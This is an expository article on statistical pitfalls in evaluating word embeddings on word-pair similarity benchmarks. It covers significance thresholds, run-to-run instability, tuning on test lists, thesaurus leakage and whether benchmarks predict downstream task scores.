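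Systems had higher average scores than humans on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language-understanding tasks. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) also ranked the results with voting rules and found that humans may still come first under some of them.

More recent work gives mixed support for rank-based methods. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examines how many data sets someone would have to manipulate to change a leaderboard. Of the methods it compares, the mean win rate was the hardest to manipulate. *DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight language models on building interactive dashboards, got the same order from the average win rate, the Bradley–Terry model and a related statistical model. All three use only which language model won each comparison, so their agreement is little evidence that an average of scores would give the same order.

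In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third. Peyrard and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing a system can change the Bradley–Terry scores of the others, though they found that this rarely matters in real data. A plain average avoids this problem because it uses scores instead of rankings, so SVD's average doesn't depend on whether GloVe is in the table. However, it treats a point on Rare Words as equal to a point on MEN.

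Peyrard and colleagues also consider a system that is slightly worse than another on most items, which are easy, and much better on a few hard ones. The Bradley–Terry model ranks it lower. They argue that if the hard items matter more, the test should contain more of them. SVD's results follow a similar pattern, with small losses on four lists and a large gain on Rare Words. Their argument assumes that someone chose the mix of items to reflect what matters, but nobody chose the mix of word-pair lists this way. Researchers built the lists over decades for different purposes, and only one of the six tests rare words. Someone who needs vectors for technical or medical text could reasonably give that list more weight than any of the standard summaries do, and someone working with everyday vocabulary could leave it out.

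## Which differences between models are larger than chance

With a window of two, SGNS beats SVD on SimLex-999 by 0.433 to 0.425, which counts as a full win. But the 999 pairs are only a sample of those that Hill and colleagues could have chosen. With other pairs, both models would have scored slightly differently, and the lead of 0.008 might have grown, vanished or reversed. Such tables seldom come with a significance test, and Faruqui and colleagues criticize this "consistent omission" in comparisons on word-pair lists.

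A significance test gives the probability that two equally good models would differ by at least as much as the two in the table. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5 per cent.

### Two scores from one set of ratings

Both models are scored on the same pairs and the same ratings, so chance affects their scores in similar ways. A list with many easy pairs raises both scores, and odd ratings lower both. These shared effects cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other, so a smaller gap is enough to show a real difference. For two models that score about 0.70 on 353 pairs, the gap would have to be about 6.3 points to be significant if each model had its own list. On a shared list, a gap of about 2.7 points would be enough if the two models' rankings of the pairs had a correlation of 0.9.

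Steiger's test, from 1980, allows for this by using three correlations: each model's score against the ratings, and the correlation between the two models. Call the scores *a* and *b*, their average *m*, the correlation between the models *c*, and the number of pairs *n*. A common form of the test is

t = (*b* − *a*) · √( (*n* − 1)(1 + *c*) / ( 2*D*(*n* − 1)/(*n* − 3) + *m*²(1 − *c*)³ ) )

*D* = 1 − *a*² − *b*² − *c*² + 2*abc*

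On a long list, model B is significantly better than model A if t is above about 1.65. For SGNS and SVD on SimLex-999, with *c* = 0.9, *D* is 0.153 and t is 0.63. If the two models were equally good, SGNS would lead by at least this much about one time in four. The formula is for Pearson correlations, so it is only approximate for Spearman's ρ.

Published tables almost never include *c*, which makes the comparison difficult in practice. According to Faruqui and colleagues, the first systematic use of Steiger's test on word-pair lists was in 2015, by Shalaby and Zadrozny. Their method, however, needs each model's full ranking of the pairs.

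### A threshold that needs only the published scores

Rastogi, Van Durme and Arora (2015), in *Multiview LSA*, assume a value for *c* instead of measuring it. They define the minimum required difference for significance (MRDS) as the smallest gap between two models that would pass Steiger's test, given that value and the length of the list. They suggest 0.9 as a reasonable upper limit for *c*, because two models that agree more closely than that may not be meaningfully different. These are their thresholds at the 5 per cent level, in points.

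| Benchmark | Pairs | Models correlate at 0.9 | At 0.7 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | 3,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Rare Words | 2,034 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| MTurk-287 | 287 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 9.7 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness subset | 252 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| WordSim-353, similarity subset | 203 | 5.1 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
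| RG-65 | 65 | 9.2 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| MC-30 | 30 | 13.8 | 23.9 | 30.6 |

The difference in scores that two models need for significance halves when the list of word pairs is about four times as long, and more than doubles when the correlation between the models drops from 0.9 to 0.5. On MC-30, even two models that agree closely must be almost 14 points apart for the difference to be significant. Rastogi and colleagues note that a 2014 paper on adjusting vectors to fit dictionaries reports gaps between competing methods on WordSim-353 that could not be significant even if the methods correlated at 0.9.

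They describe MRDS as a liberal threshold. They explain that if the models correlate no higher than assumed, a gap below the threshold can never be significant, but a gap above it may still be chance. The second point matters most, because many models correlate below 0.9. In their results, their vectors correlate with GloVe's at 0.62 on SimLex-999 and 0.58 on the relatedness subset of WordSim-353, and with word2vec's at 0.78 and 0.81. At a correlation of 0.7, a lead on SimLex-999 has to reach 4.0 points, so a three-point lead that passes the usual 2.3-point threshold is weak evidence that one model is better.

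The guarantee about gaps below the threshold holds for very weak models, but for good models a gap slightly below the threshold can be significant. The gap that Steiger's test requires also depends on the scores themselves, and Rastogi and colleagues chose a gap large enough to pass whatever the scores are. The required gap is largest when both scores are near zero, where the formula above reproduces their printed thresholds, and it shrinks as scores rise. For example, two models that score about 0.75 on MEN and correlate at 0.9 need to be only 0.9 points apart, not 1.3.

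In their results table, they mark a gain of 2.8 points on WordSim-353 and one of 6.4 points on RG-65 as significant, although their thresholds are 3.9 and 9.2 points. At these scores, both gains pass the test itself if the models correlate at 0.9, though the WordSim-353 gain barely does.

The thresholds are also for a one-sided test, which suits someone who decided beforehand which model should be better. Someone who picks the leader from a table and then tests its lead should use a two-sided test, which raises each threshold by about a fifth (from 1.3 to 1.6 points for MEN).

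### The leads in the 2015 table

The table below applies the thresholds to Levy and colleagues' cross-validated scores for a window of two. The last column gives the gap that the formula requires at the actual scores. Both the threshold and the last column assume a correlation of 0.9 between the models.

| Benchmark | Leader and runner-up | Lead | MRDS | Gap needed at these scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
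| WordSim-353, similarity subset | SGNS, SVD | 1.7 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness subset | PPMI, SGNS | 2.4 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| MEN | SVD, SGNS | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| MTurk-287 | SGNS, PPMI | 0.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Rare Words | SVD, PPMI | **5.1** | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| SimLex-999 | SGNS, SVD | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Only SVD's lead on Rare Words exceeds the threshold, and it does so by both standards. It would pass even if the two models correlated at only 0.5, where the threshold is 3.6 points, and would still pass at that correlation if only 750 of the pairs had vectors. SGNS's three wins and PPMI's only win are within the range of chance. In their abstract, Levy and colleagues describe the differences between methods as "mostly local or insignificant", which fits five of these six lists.

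Widening the window changes little. Of the 18 gaps between SVD and SGNS across the three windows, four exceed the thresholds for a correlation of 0.9. Three are SVD's leads on Rare Words, and the fourth is SGNS's five-point lead on MTurk-287 with a window of ten.

The comparison is approximate because Steiger's test is designed for one score from one set of vectors on the whole list, while a cross-validated score averages the scores on two half-lists, possibly with different settings. Averaging recovers most of the precision of the full list, but choosing the settings adds some random variation that the formula doesn't account for.

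A statistically significant gap can also mislead. In the 2014 comparison by Baroni and colleagues, the best prediction-based setting led the best count-based one by 11 points on WordSim-353, which exceeds even the 8.7-point threshold for models that correlate at 0.5. Much of that lead came from uneven tuning rather than the choice of word pairs, and Steiger's test only measures chance in that choice.

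### Training the same model twice

Steiger's test treats each model's vectors as fixed, but many training methods are partly random. Word2vec starts from random vectors and draws random context words, so two runs on the same text produce different vectors.

Hellrich and Hahn (2016), in *Bad Company*, trained skip-gram models on English and German books from 1900–1904 and 2005–2009, three times with each setting. For English fiction with negative sampling, all three models gave the same nearest neighbour for 11 per cent of words after one pass through the older texts, and for 57 per cent after ten passes through the newer ones. The nearest neighbour of *romantic* in the older texts was *lazzaroni* in one run, *fanciful* in another and *melancholies* in the third. Yet the three models' scores on word-pair lists differed by amounts that Hellrich and Hahn call negligible.

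Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) found similar instability in neighbours. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, they trained word2vec and GloVe vectors five times per setting on news articles and European Parliament proceedings, and compared each word's ten nearest neighbours. The neighbours were often unstable even for words that appear 100 to 200 times. In one example, three word2vec models trained on the same arts articles shared on average four of the ten neighbours of *international*.

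The choice of texts can matter as much as the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno trained four algorithms 50 times in each of three ways on six small collections, including court opinions and Reddit posts. They kept the documents in a fixed order, shuffled them, or drew a bootstrap sample, which has the same size but is drawn with replacement, so some documents repeat and others are left out. The cosines consistently varied more when the documents were resampled. In seven bootstrap runs on the opinions of one US appeals court, no word was among the ten nearest neighbours of *pregnancy* every time. Antoniak and Mimno advise averaging cosines over many bootstrap samples, especially for small collections.

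Benchmark scores are much steadier than neighbour lists because ρ depends on hundreds or thousands of pairs. A word may have twenty near neighbours with almost the same cosine, so a tiny change can alter which comes first. The same change barely affects how the word's pairs rank in a benchmark.

Hellrich, Kampe and Hahn (2018), in *The Influence of Down-Sampling Strategies on SVD Word Embedding Stability*, provide the best evidence on whether retraining changes how models rank. They trained ten models for each of five method variants on three collections: 28 million words of recent American English, 550 million words of news and 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia. They then repeated all of this on resampled texts, drawing a new sample for each model. They kept only one copy of any text drawn more than once, so each sample was about two-thirds of the original size. For each collection they report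 average scores on MEN, MTurk-287, SimLex-999 and WordSim-353, which gives twelve comparisons of the five variants.

Resampling the texts changed the winner in three of the twelve comparisons. All three were among the eight in which the original lead was half a point or less. The winner stayed the same in the other four, where the original leads ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 points. Each score is an average of ten models, so winners in a table based on single runs would change more often.

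For one SVD variant, Hellrich and colleagues also report the spread between runs, which is ±0.1 points on MEN and ±1.5 on MTurk-287. If these are standard deviations and a competing model varies as much, a model that is truly 0.7 points better on MTurk-287 would score lower about 37 per cent of the time when each is trained once. On MEN, a model that is truly 0.4 points better would score lower less than 1 per cent of the time. The choice of word pairs adds further random variation, and both kinds of variation are larger on short lists.

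SVD has no random step. Its results vary because some word–context pairs are randomly skipped during counting to reduce the influence of frequent words and distant neighbours. Hellrich and colleagues replaced the skipping with fractional counts, so that a pair with a 30 per cent chance of being counted adds 0.3 to the table. Ten runs on the same text then gave identical neighbours, and scores were about as good or better in most cases. Even without randomness, a method can score differently on other text. On the resampled news articles, the lists of ten neighbours differed, and their overlap measure fell from 1 to 0.635.

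### Testing many benchmarks at once

A test at the 5 per cent level wrongly finds a difference between equally good models one time in twenty, so the chance of at least one false win grows with the number of columns in a table. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* that with 100 independent tests of equally good models, this chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The same calculation gives 26 per cent for six lists and 40 per cent for ten. Testing each list separately and counting the significant wins, a common practice in language research, is therefore unsound even when each test is done correctly.

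Dror and colleagues separate two questions: on how many datasets one algorithm is better than another, and on which ones. Asking for a difference on every dataset is usually too strict, while a difference on at least one says little about consistency. They therefore test whether there is a difference on at least *u* of *N* datasets and look for the largest *u* that passes. For datasets that may depend on one another, as overlapping word-pair lists do, they recommend a method based on the Bonferroni correction:

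1. Sort the *N* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by *N*. If the result is at most 0.05, there is a difference on at least one dataset.
3. Multiply the second smallest by *N* − 1. If the result is at most 0.05, there is a difference on at least two.
4. Continue in this way, and stop at the first failure.

With a window of two, SGNS scores higher than SVD on four of six benchmarks. If the models correlate at 0.9, however, the method supports one win for SVD and none for SGNS. The smallest p-value in SGNS's favour is 0.19, on the similarity subset of WordSim-353, and multiplying it by six gives more than 1. SVD's p-value on Rare Words is far below 0.001 and easily passes when multiplied by six. Its second smallest is 0.21, on MEN, which fails when multiplied by five.

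The two methods may be equally good on five lists and differ on one, so this does not make SVD the better model. SGNS could still have a small, consistent advantage, but six overlapping lists are too few to show one. Demšar objects to counting only significant wins because doing so can miss such advantages.

Hellrich and colleagues tested whether one method is better overall. They pooled each method's average scores on four word-pair lists and two sets of analogies, over the three collections and their resampled versions, giving 36 scores per method. A first test found differences among the five methods. A second test, corrected for multiple comparisons, compared SVD with fractional counts against each of the others. This version of SVD was significantly better than GloVe (p = 0.027) and the two older versions of SVD, but not significantly different from SGNS (p = 0.101).

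The resampled collections consist of texts from the originals, so the 36 scores overlap a great deal and the p-values are probably too small. The overall test finds no significant difference between SGNS and SVD with fractional counts because there are large gaps in both directions. With the news articles, SGNS scores 0.675 on MTurk-287 and SVD scores 0.568. With the small American collection, SVD scores 0.702 on MEN and SGNS scores 0.642. The test result therefore doesn't mean that the two models perform alike, which matters to anyone choosing vectors for a small collection.

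### The 2014 and 2024 GloVe vectors

*A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) shows how much these checks can add to a table without significance tests. The paper presents GloVe vectors retrained on newer text, because the 2014 versions have no vector for words such as *covid*. It compares old and new vectors of four lengths, trained on Wikipedia and news articles. The 2014 vectors score higher in all twelve comparisons. The table gives their lead in points, with the MRDS thresholds below.

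| Dimensions | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | MEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 300 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| *MRDS, models correlate at 0.9* | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| *MRDS, models correlate at 0.7* | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

If the correlation between the old and new vectors is 0.9, five of the twelve leads pass, including all three at 300 dimensions. If it is 0.7, only the lead on MEN at 300 dimensions passes. If we use the gaps that Steiger's formula requires at the actual scores, six pass at 0.9 and three at 0.7. Carlson and colleagues do not report the correlation, so we can't tell which case applies.

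Carlson and colleagues describe the new vectors as comparable to the old on similarity tasks, while acknowledging a drop at 300 dimensions. This is fair at 50 and 100 dimensions, but at 300 the old vectors are probably better on all three lists. A separate count in the paper supports this. Carlson and colleagues rescaled the human ratings to the range of the cosine and counted the word pairs on which only one set of vectors came within 0.3 of the rating. On MEN, the old vectors were closer on 197 such pairs and the new ones on 70. The counts were 43 to 14 on SimLex-999 and 24 to 10 on WordSim-353. If both sets were equally good, each split should be close to even, and a split as lopsided as 24 to 10 would occur by chance only about one time in forty. Unlike ρ, this count depends on the size of the cosines.

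The new vectors trained on Dolma, a much larger collection of mostly web text, do even worse. At 300 dimensions they score lower than the 2014 vectors by 7.4 points on WordSim-353, 10.1 on SimLex-999 and 8.6 on MEN, and all three gaps pass even at 0.7. Carlson and colleagues found that the ten pairs on which the Dolma vectors differed most from the SimLex-999 ratings were all antonyms with high cosines, such as *agree* and *argue*.

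Neither test accounts for random variation between training runs. Carlson and colleagues fixed the random seeds and report one set of new vectors for each length and collection, so the table doesn't show how much another run would have changed the scores. The agreement across four lengths is somewhat reassuring, but the twelve comparisons are not independent because they use the same three lists and nearly the same text.

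### Resampling runs as well as questions

Loganathan, Anand and colleagues (2026) handle both kinds of luck together in *Sparse PPMI Graph Averaging for Random Indexing Embeddings*. Random indexing builds word vectors with little computation and no training. It gives every word a random vector of mostly zeros, then adds up the random vectors of a word's neighbours in the text to get its embedding. Loganathan and colleagues blend each word's embedding with the average embedding of the words most strongly associated with it, and rescale the result.

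The test used a collection of fairy tales with 1.4 million words and analogies about family relations. The vectors were compared before and after blending for each of five random seeds. Accuracy rose by 11.3 points on average, from 19.4 to 30.7 per cent.

A nested bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the gain. It draws five seeds with replacement from the original five, then draws questions with replacement, and calculates the gain on that sample. After many repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the gains form a confidence interval, here 6.9 to 15.9 points. The interval is wide because there were only 272 questions and five seeds, but it excludes zero.

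They then ran the same analysis on 40 more general questions, where the method lowered accuracy by 6 points, with an interval from −13.5 to −0.5. They limit their claim to family analogies in the fairy tales and say that the results do not show that the method works in general. With a single run and only the family questions, they would have reported an 11-point improvement and missed the loss on the general questions.

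The same procedure would work for word-pair lists, with pairs in place of questions and the difference in ρ in place of the gain in accuracy. Loganathan and colleagues did not apply it to their similarity scores, which come from a single seed. Blending raises their score on SimLex-999 from −0.056 to 0.020, but only 889 of the 999 pairs had vectors, and a model that ordered that many pairs at random would often score further from zero than 0.020.

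## Models trained on thesauri in a 2019 survey of nineteen datasets

Most of the models compared so far learned from text alone. Others also learned from lists of synonyms and antonyms, and the best of these score about 30 points higher on SimLex-999 than the vectors they started from, a gap far too large to be chance.

Juan Lastra-Díaz, Josu Goikoetxea and colleagues compared both kinds in *A reproducible survey on word embeddings and ontology-based methods for word similarity* (2019). They scored eleven published sets of vectors, along with measures that use only WordNet, on nineteen word-pair datasets. They ran everything in one program, HESML, so no method benefited from differences in how the data was handled. They conclude that vectors combining text with hand-built knowledge give the best results.

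They also released each method's score for every word pair, so anyone can calculate the correlation between two models' scores, which Steiger's test requires. Their companion article, *Reproducibility dataset for a large experimental survey on word embeddings* (2019), has a table that matches datasets to output files, but eight of its nineteen rows name the wrong file. The row for SimLex-999, for instance, names the file of scores for MEN.

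The same group's follow-up, *A large reproducible benchmark of ontology-based methods and word embeddings* (2020), gives a protocol for reproducing the results exactly and corrects a mismatch in the MC-28 ratings. Exact reproduction confirms that the results follow from the released files, but it can't show how the models would rank after retraining or on new word pairs.

### Two groups of datasets

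Lastra-Díaz and colleagues label nine datasets as similarity and ten as relatedness. On the similarity datasets, their significance tests compare Attract-Repel, a model trained on synonyms and antonyms, with the other vectors. On the relatedness datasets, the tests compare Paragram-ws, a model trained on paraphrases, with the others. Researchers usually use such tests to compare the best-scoring model with the rest, so each of these models probably led its own group.

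The nine similarity datasets come from only four collections. SimLex-999 appears four times, once whole and once for each part of speech. RG-65, MC-28 and a newer set of ratings for the RG-65 pairs form the second collection, and SimVerb-3500 and the similarity subset of WordSim-353 are the other two. A plain average over the nine datasets would give SimLex-999 and its parts 44 per cent of the weight and SimVerb-3500 only 11 per cent, although SimVerb-3500 has more pairs than the other eight combined.

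The relatedness group has ten datasets, but earlier catalogues list four of them (YP-130, SCWS and two versions of Rare Words) as similarity benchmarks. Moving these four to the similarity group would change the averages of both groups.

### How WordNet scores a pair

WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, one for each meaning, and links the sets. For nouns and verbs the main link is "is a kind of", which forms a hierarchy. The simplest similarity measures count the links between two meanings. A car is a kind of motor vehicle and a bicycle is a kind of wheeled vehicle, so each is a few links below a meaning that covers both.

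Counting links treats every step as equally large, although a step between two broad categories covers more ground than a step between two narrow ones. Many measures therefore use information content:

IC(*c*) = −log P(*c*)

P(*c*) is the probability that a word in a text refers to *c* or to any kind of *c*. Broad meanings are common and have low information content. Lin's measure, from 1998, compares what two meanings share with what each contains:

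sim(*a*, *b*) = 2 · IC(*s*) / (IC(*a*) + IC(*b*))

Here *s* is the most specific meaning that covers both. Suppose the probabilities are 0.0008 for *car*, 0.0001 for *bicycle*, 0.0002 for *petrol*, 0.002 for *wheeled vehicle* and 0.5 for *physical thing*. The most specific meaning that covers *car* and *bicycle* is *wheeled vehicle*, so the pair scores 0.76. For *car* and *petrol* it is *physical thing*, so that pair scores 0.09.

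A measure based on WordNet's hierarchy suits similarity benchmarks but does badly on relatedness, because the hierarchy doesn't record facts such as that cars burn petrol. Even on similarity, it cannot score the 111 adjective pairs in SimLex-999, because WordNet does not arrange adjectives in this kind of hierarchy. WordNet also places *north* and *south* side by side as compass points, so the measure treats them as similar, while SimLex-999 raters scored opposites low.

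### Three ways of reshaping vectors

Paragram, counter-fitting and Attract-Repel all start from vectors learned from text and then move them to fit lists of word pairs.

Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *From Paraphrase Database to Compositional Paraphrase Model and Back*, introduced Paragram. Its word pairs come from the Paraphrase Database (PPDB), which a program compiled from translated texts by looking for English phrases that share a translation. For each pair of paraphrases *x*₁ and *x*₂, training picks a contrasting word for each from the same small batch of pairs, often the most similar one. The cost of the pair is

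max(0, δ − cos(*x*₁, *x*₂) + cos(*x*₁, *t*₁)) + max(0, δ − cos(*x*₁, *x*₂) + cos(*x*₂, *t*₂))

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the contrasting words. The cost falls to zero once the paraphrases are closer to each other than to the contrasting words by at least the margin δ. A further penalty keeps the vectors near their starting positions. The 300-dimensional version learned from 169,591 pairs.

Paragram is trained without antonyms. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) added them in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*. With the paper's settings, the loss for a pair of synonyms is 1 minus their cosine, and the loss for a pair of antonyms is their cosine if it is above zero, and zero otherwise. Training therefore pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms towards a right angle. A third term penalizes drift between words that were neighbours in the original vectors. The procedure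 takes under two minutes on a laptop.

The lists contained 31,828 synonym pairs from PPDB and 12,802 antonym pairs from PPDB and WordNet. These are the SimLex-999 scores with different parts of the lists, starting from GloVe and from the version of Paragram tuned on SimLex-999.

| Lists used | GloVe | Paragram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| PPDB antonyms | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| PPDB synonyms | 0.46 | 0.68 |
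| WordNet antonyms | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.74 |

WordNet's antonyms help most. Opposites such as *expensive* and *inexpensive* appear in nearly the same contexts, so models trained on text place them close together, and a list of antonyms corrects this. Synonyms add nothing to Paragram, which had already learned from PPDB. Retrofitting, an earlier method that only pulls similar words together, raised GloVe's score from 0.41 to 0.53 but lowered Paragram's by 0.01.

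The gain should not carry over to WordSim-353, whose raters were told to treat antonyms as similar. Mrkšić and colleagues report no scores for that dataset and say they do not expect vectors tuned for similarity to do better on relatedness.

Attract-Repel (2017) combines the two approaches. Like Paragram, it compares each pair with contrasting words instead of aiming for a fixed cosine. Synonyms must be closer to each other than to their nearest contrasting words by a margin of 0.6. Antonyms must be at least as far from each other as from the most distant words in the batch. Each batch contains 50 synonym pairs and 50 antonym pairs. Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues report in *Post-Specialisation* (2018) that the lists held 640,435 synonym pairs from PPDB and 11,939 antonym pairs from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary that incorporates WordNet.

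### When the benchmark chose the settings

The survey includes two versions of Paragram, which start from the same GloVe vectors and use the same word pairs. Wieting and colleagues tuned the batch size, the margin, the penalty strength and the method of picking contrasting words on WordSim-353 for Paragram-ws and on SimLex-999 for Paragram-sl.

| Vectors | SimLex-999 | WordSim-353 | Similarity subset | Relatedness subset |
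|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.376 | 0.579 | 0.630 | 0.571 |
| Paragram-ws | 0.667 | 0.769 | 0.814 | 0.730 |
| Paragram-sl | 0.685 | 0.720 | 0.779 | 0.652 |

Each version of Paragram outscores the other on the benchmark used to tune it. The fair scores are those on the benchmark each version was not tuned on, 0.667 for Paragram-ws on SimLex-999 and 0.720 for Paragram-sl on WordSim-353. Tuning on the test list adds 1.8 points on SimLex-999 and 4.9 on WordSim-353, while the paraphrases add 29 and 14 points, respectively. Tuning therefore explains little of the improvement over GloVe.

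Wieting and colleagues had also run a cleaner test with 25-dimensional vectors. They chose settings that scored high on the similarity subset of WordSim-353 and low on the relatedness subset, and kept SimLex-999 for the final test. The SimLex-999 score rose from 0.21 to 0.56, and reached only 0.57 when they later chose settings on SimLex-999 itself. For the 300-dimensional vectors, the cleaner rule gave 0.640, which they say was still higher than any other result they knew of. That is 2.7 points below Paragram-ws, so a rule designed to favour similarity did worse on a similarity benchmark than simply maximising the WordSim-353 score.

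The advantage is small because there were only a few settings to choose, but it still matters in a ranking, where a few points can decide first place. Paragram-ws had an advantage on two of the survey's ten relatedness datasets, WordSim-353 and its relatedness subset. Paragram-sl had one on four of the nine similarity datasets, because its settings were chosen using SimLex-999 and its three parts. The counter-fitted vectors that reached 0.74 started from Paragram-sl and inherited its advantage. A fairer ranking would exclude from each model's score the datasets used to build that model.

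Wieting and colleagues say the two versions reach human level on both SimLex-999 and WordSim-353, but they measure human agreement differently for each list. For SimLex-999 they use the agreement between two raters, which is the lower measure, and for WordSim-353 they use the higher one, the agreement between one rater and the average. Mrkšić and colleagues point out that neither Paragram nor the counter-fitted vectors reach the higher measure on SimLex-999, which is 0.78.

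The baselines also differ between papers. GloVe scores 0.376 on SimLex-999 in the Paragram paper and 0.41 in the counter-fitting paper, although both papers describe 300-dimensional vectors trained on web text. They may have used different releases, and they treated the vocabulary differently, so gains measured from the two baselines are not quite comparable.

### When the word lists cover the benchmark

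The second worry is that the synonym lists used in training contain word pairs from the benchmarks. If *vanish* and *disappear* are on a list, a model that places them close together is reproducing its training data. This is more likely with SimLex-999 because its instructions explained similarity through synonyms, the same relation that the lists record.

Mrkšić and colleagues partly checked this on the 17 pairs that Paragram misplaced most badly on SimLex-999, such as *sunset* and *sunrise*, which it put too close together, and *violent* and *angry*, which it put too far apart. Counter-fitting corrected eight of the pairs, five of which were not in the lists. They conclude that the method also works indirectly, because moving one word affects others. This is good evidence that the gain is more than copying, but eight pairs out of 999 are too few to show how much more. The words in those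 five pairs may also be listed with other words. If *polite* moves because it is listed with a synonym, its distance from *proper* changes too.

Wieting and colleagues made sure that none of their training phrase pairs appeared in their phrase benchmark, though the same phrase could appear in both as part of different pairs. They don't describe doing the same for their training word pairs and SimLex-999.

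A stricter check removes every list entry that contains a benchmark word. Ponti, Vulić and colleagues (2018) did this in *Adversarial Propagation and Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer of Word Vector Specialization*, using different lists of about a million synonym pairs and 381,000 antonym pairs from WordNet and Roget's Thesaurus. Before the removal, the lists contained 99.2 per cent of the words in SimLex-999 and 99.9 per cent of those in SimVerb-3500, but only 15.3 per cent of the vocabulary of a standard set of word2vec vectors.

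Attract-Repel moves only the words in its lists, so once the SimLex-999 words are removed from those lists, its SimLex-999 score must equal that of the original vectors. The two scores are equal in the first two rows below, which come from Wizwand's *Word Similarity on English SimLex-999 (Disjoint setting, test)*, a leaderboard that collects published scores.

| Method, with no benchmark word in the lists | GloVe | Word2vec |
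|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.407 | 0.414 |
| Attract-Repel | 0.407 | 0.414 |
| Post-specialisation | 0.645 | 0.553 |
| Adversarial post-specialisation | 0.652 | 0.581 |

Post-specialisation, a method by Vulić and colleagues, extends these changes to words outside the lists. It trains a neural network on the listed words to predict each word's new vector from its old one, then applies the network to all other words. Ponti and colleagues added a second network that is trained to distinguish the predicted vectors from real Attract-Repel vectors, which pushes the first network toward more realistic predictions.

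These results show that the extended methods do more than copy the lists. They raise GloVe's score on SimLex-999 by 24 points even though the lists contain no SimLex-999 words, so they must capture something general about how to rearrange the vectors. But the gains of plain Attract-Repel, the version in the 2019 survey, depend on the benchmark words being in its lists. Its advantage on SimLex-999 is useful to anyone whose vocabulary the lists cover, but it offers nothing for other words, and the benchmark cannot reveal this because almost all its words are listed. The 15.3 per cent figure exaggerates the problem for ordinary text, because common words are more likely to be listed than rare ones.

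Using a thesaurus is legitimate and makes sense for tasks that need synonyms. But a table that ranks Attract-Repel above word2vec is a poor guide to which learning method is better, because Attract-Repel uses information people wrote down about words, while word2vec learns only from text.

### Averaging two models

The survey's other main finding is that a simple average of the scores of the best vectors with those of another model or a WordNet-based measure improves on the previous best results "by a large margin". The arithmetic shows when to expect this. If two models correlate with the ratings at *a* and *b*, and with each other at *c*, the average of their standardised scores correlates with the ratings at

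(*a* + *b*) / √(2(1 + *c*))

The formula is exact for Pearson correlations. If two models each score 0.70 and correlate with each other at 0.9, their average scores 0.72. If they correlate at only 0.7, the average scores 0.76, because more of their errors cancel. A model that makes different mistakes improves the average more than a near-copy does, so a WordNet-based measure, which doesn't use a word's contexts, is a natural choice to combine with vectors learned from text.

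The second model must also be accurate enough for the combination to help. If the first model scores 0.70 and the two models correlate at 0.7, adding a second model that scores below about 0.59 lowers the combined score. A WordNet-based measure may therefore improve results on noun similarity but worsen them on relatedness.

Choosing which models to average is another form of tuning. Eleven sets of vectors make 55 pairs, and if researchers pick the best combination using the same datasets they score it on, some of its margin is luck. Anyone can check how much by cross-validating the choice on the released scores.

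## Whether word-pair rankings predict results on language tasks

Reshaping vectors with a thesaurus adds about 30 points on SimLex-999. Someone building a part-of-speech tagger or a program that sorts film reviews wants to know whether those points will help there too. Hill and colleagues argued that a similarity score is a good stand-in when the vectors' eventual use is unknown, but they gave no evidence from applications. Other researchers have looked for it in much the same way:

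1. Collect several sets of vectors.
2. Score each set on a word-pair benchmark.
3. Give each set to the same program for a downstream task, and record how well the program does.
4. Correlate the two columns of scores across the sets of vectors.

If ρ is near 1, the benchmark and the task rank the models in nearly the same order. Each model is one data point, so a study of six models has only six, even if the benchmark has 3,000 word pairs.

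Three of the usual tasks label the words of a sentence in order. Part-of-speech tagging marks nouns, verbs and so on; chunking groups words into phrases; and named-entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations. Most of the others classify whole texts, for example as favourable or unfavourable.

### Six models, two tasks

*Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings* (Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues, 2015) compares six kinds of 50-dimensional vectors learned from Wikipedia. Three are CBOW, GloVe, and Collobert and Weston's vectors. The other three (TSCCA, Hellinger PCA and random projections) compress a table of counts. The task scores are F-scores out of 100, which combine the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds.

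| Model | WordSim-353 | Chunking | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 0.640 | 93.93 | 75.78 |
| GloVe | 0.548 | 93.93 | 74.87 |
| TSCCA | 0.544 | 94.09 | 75.02 |
| Collobert and Weston | 0.498 | 94.12 | 72.37 |
| Hellinger PCA | 0.329 | 93.96 | 69.45 |
| Random projections | 0.195 | 93.90 | 62.95 |

Across the six models, WordSim-353 scores correlate at 0.94 with film-review scores and at 0.06 with chunking scores. Schnabel and colleagues had expected chunking to depend more on syntax and film-review classification more on meaning.

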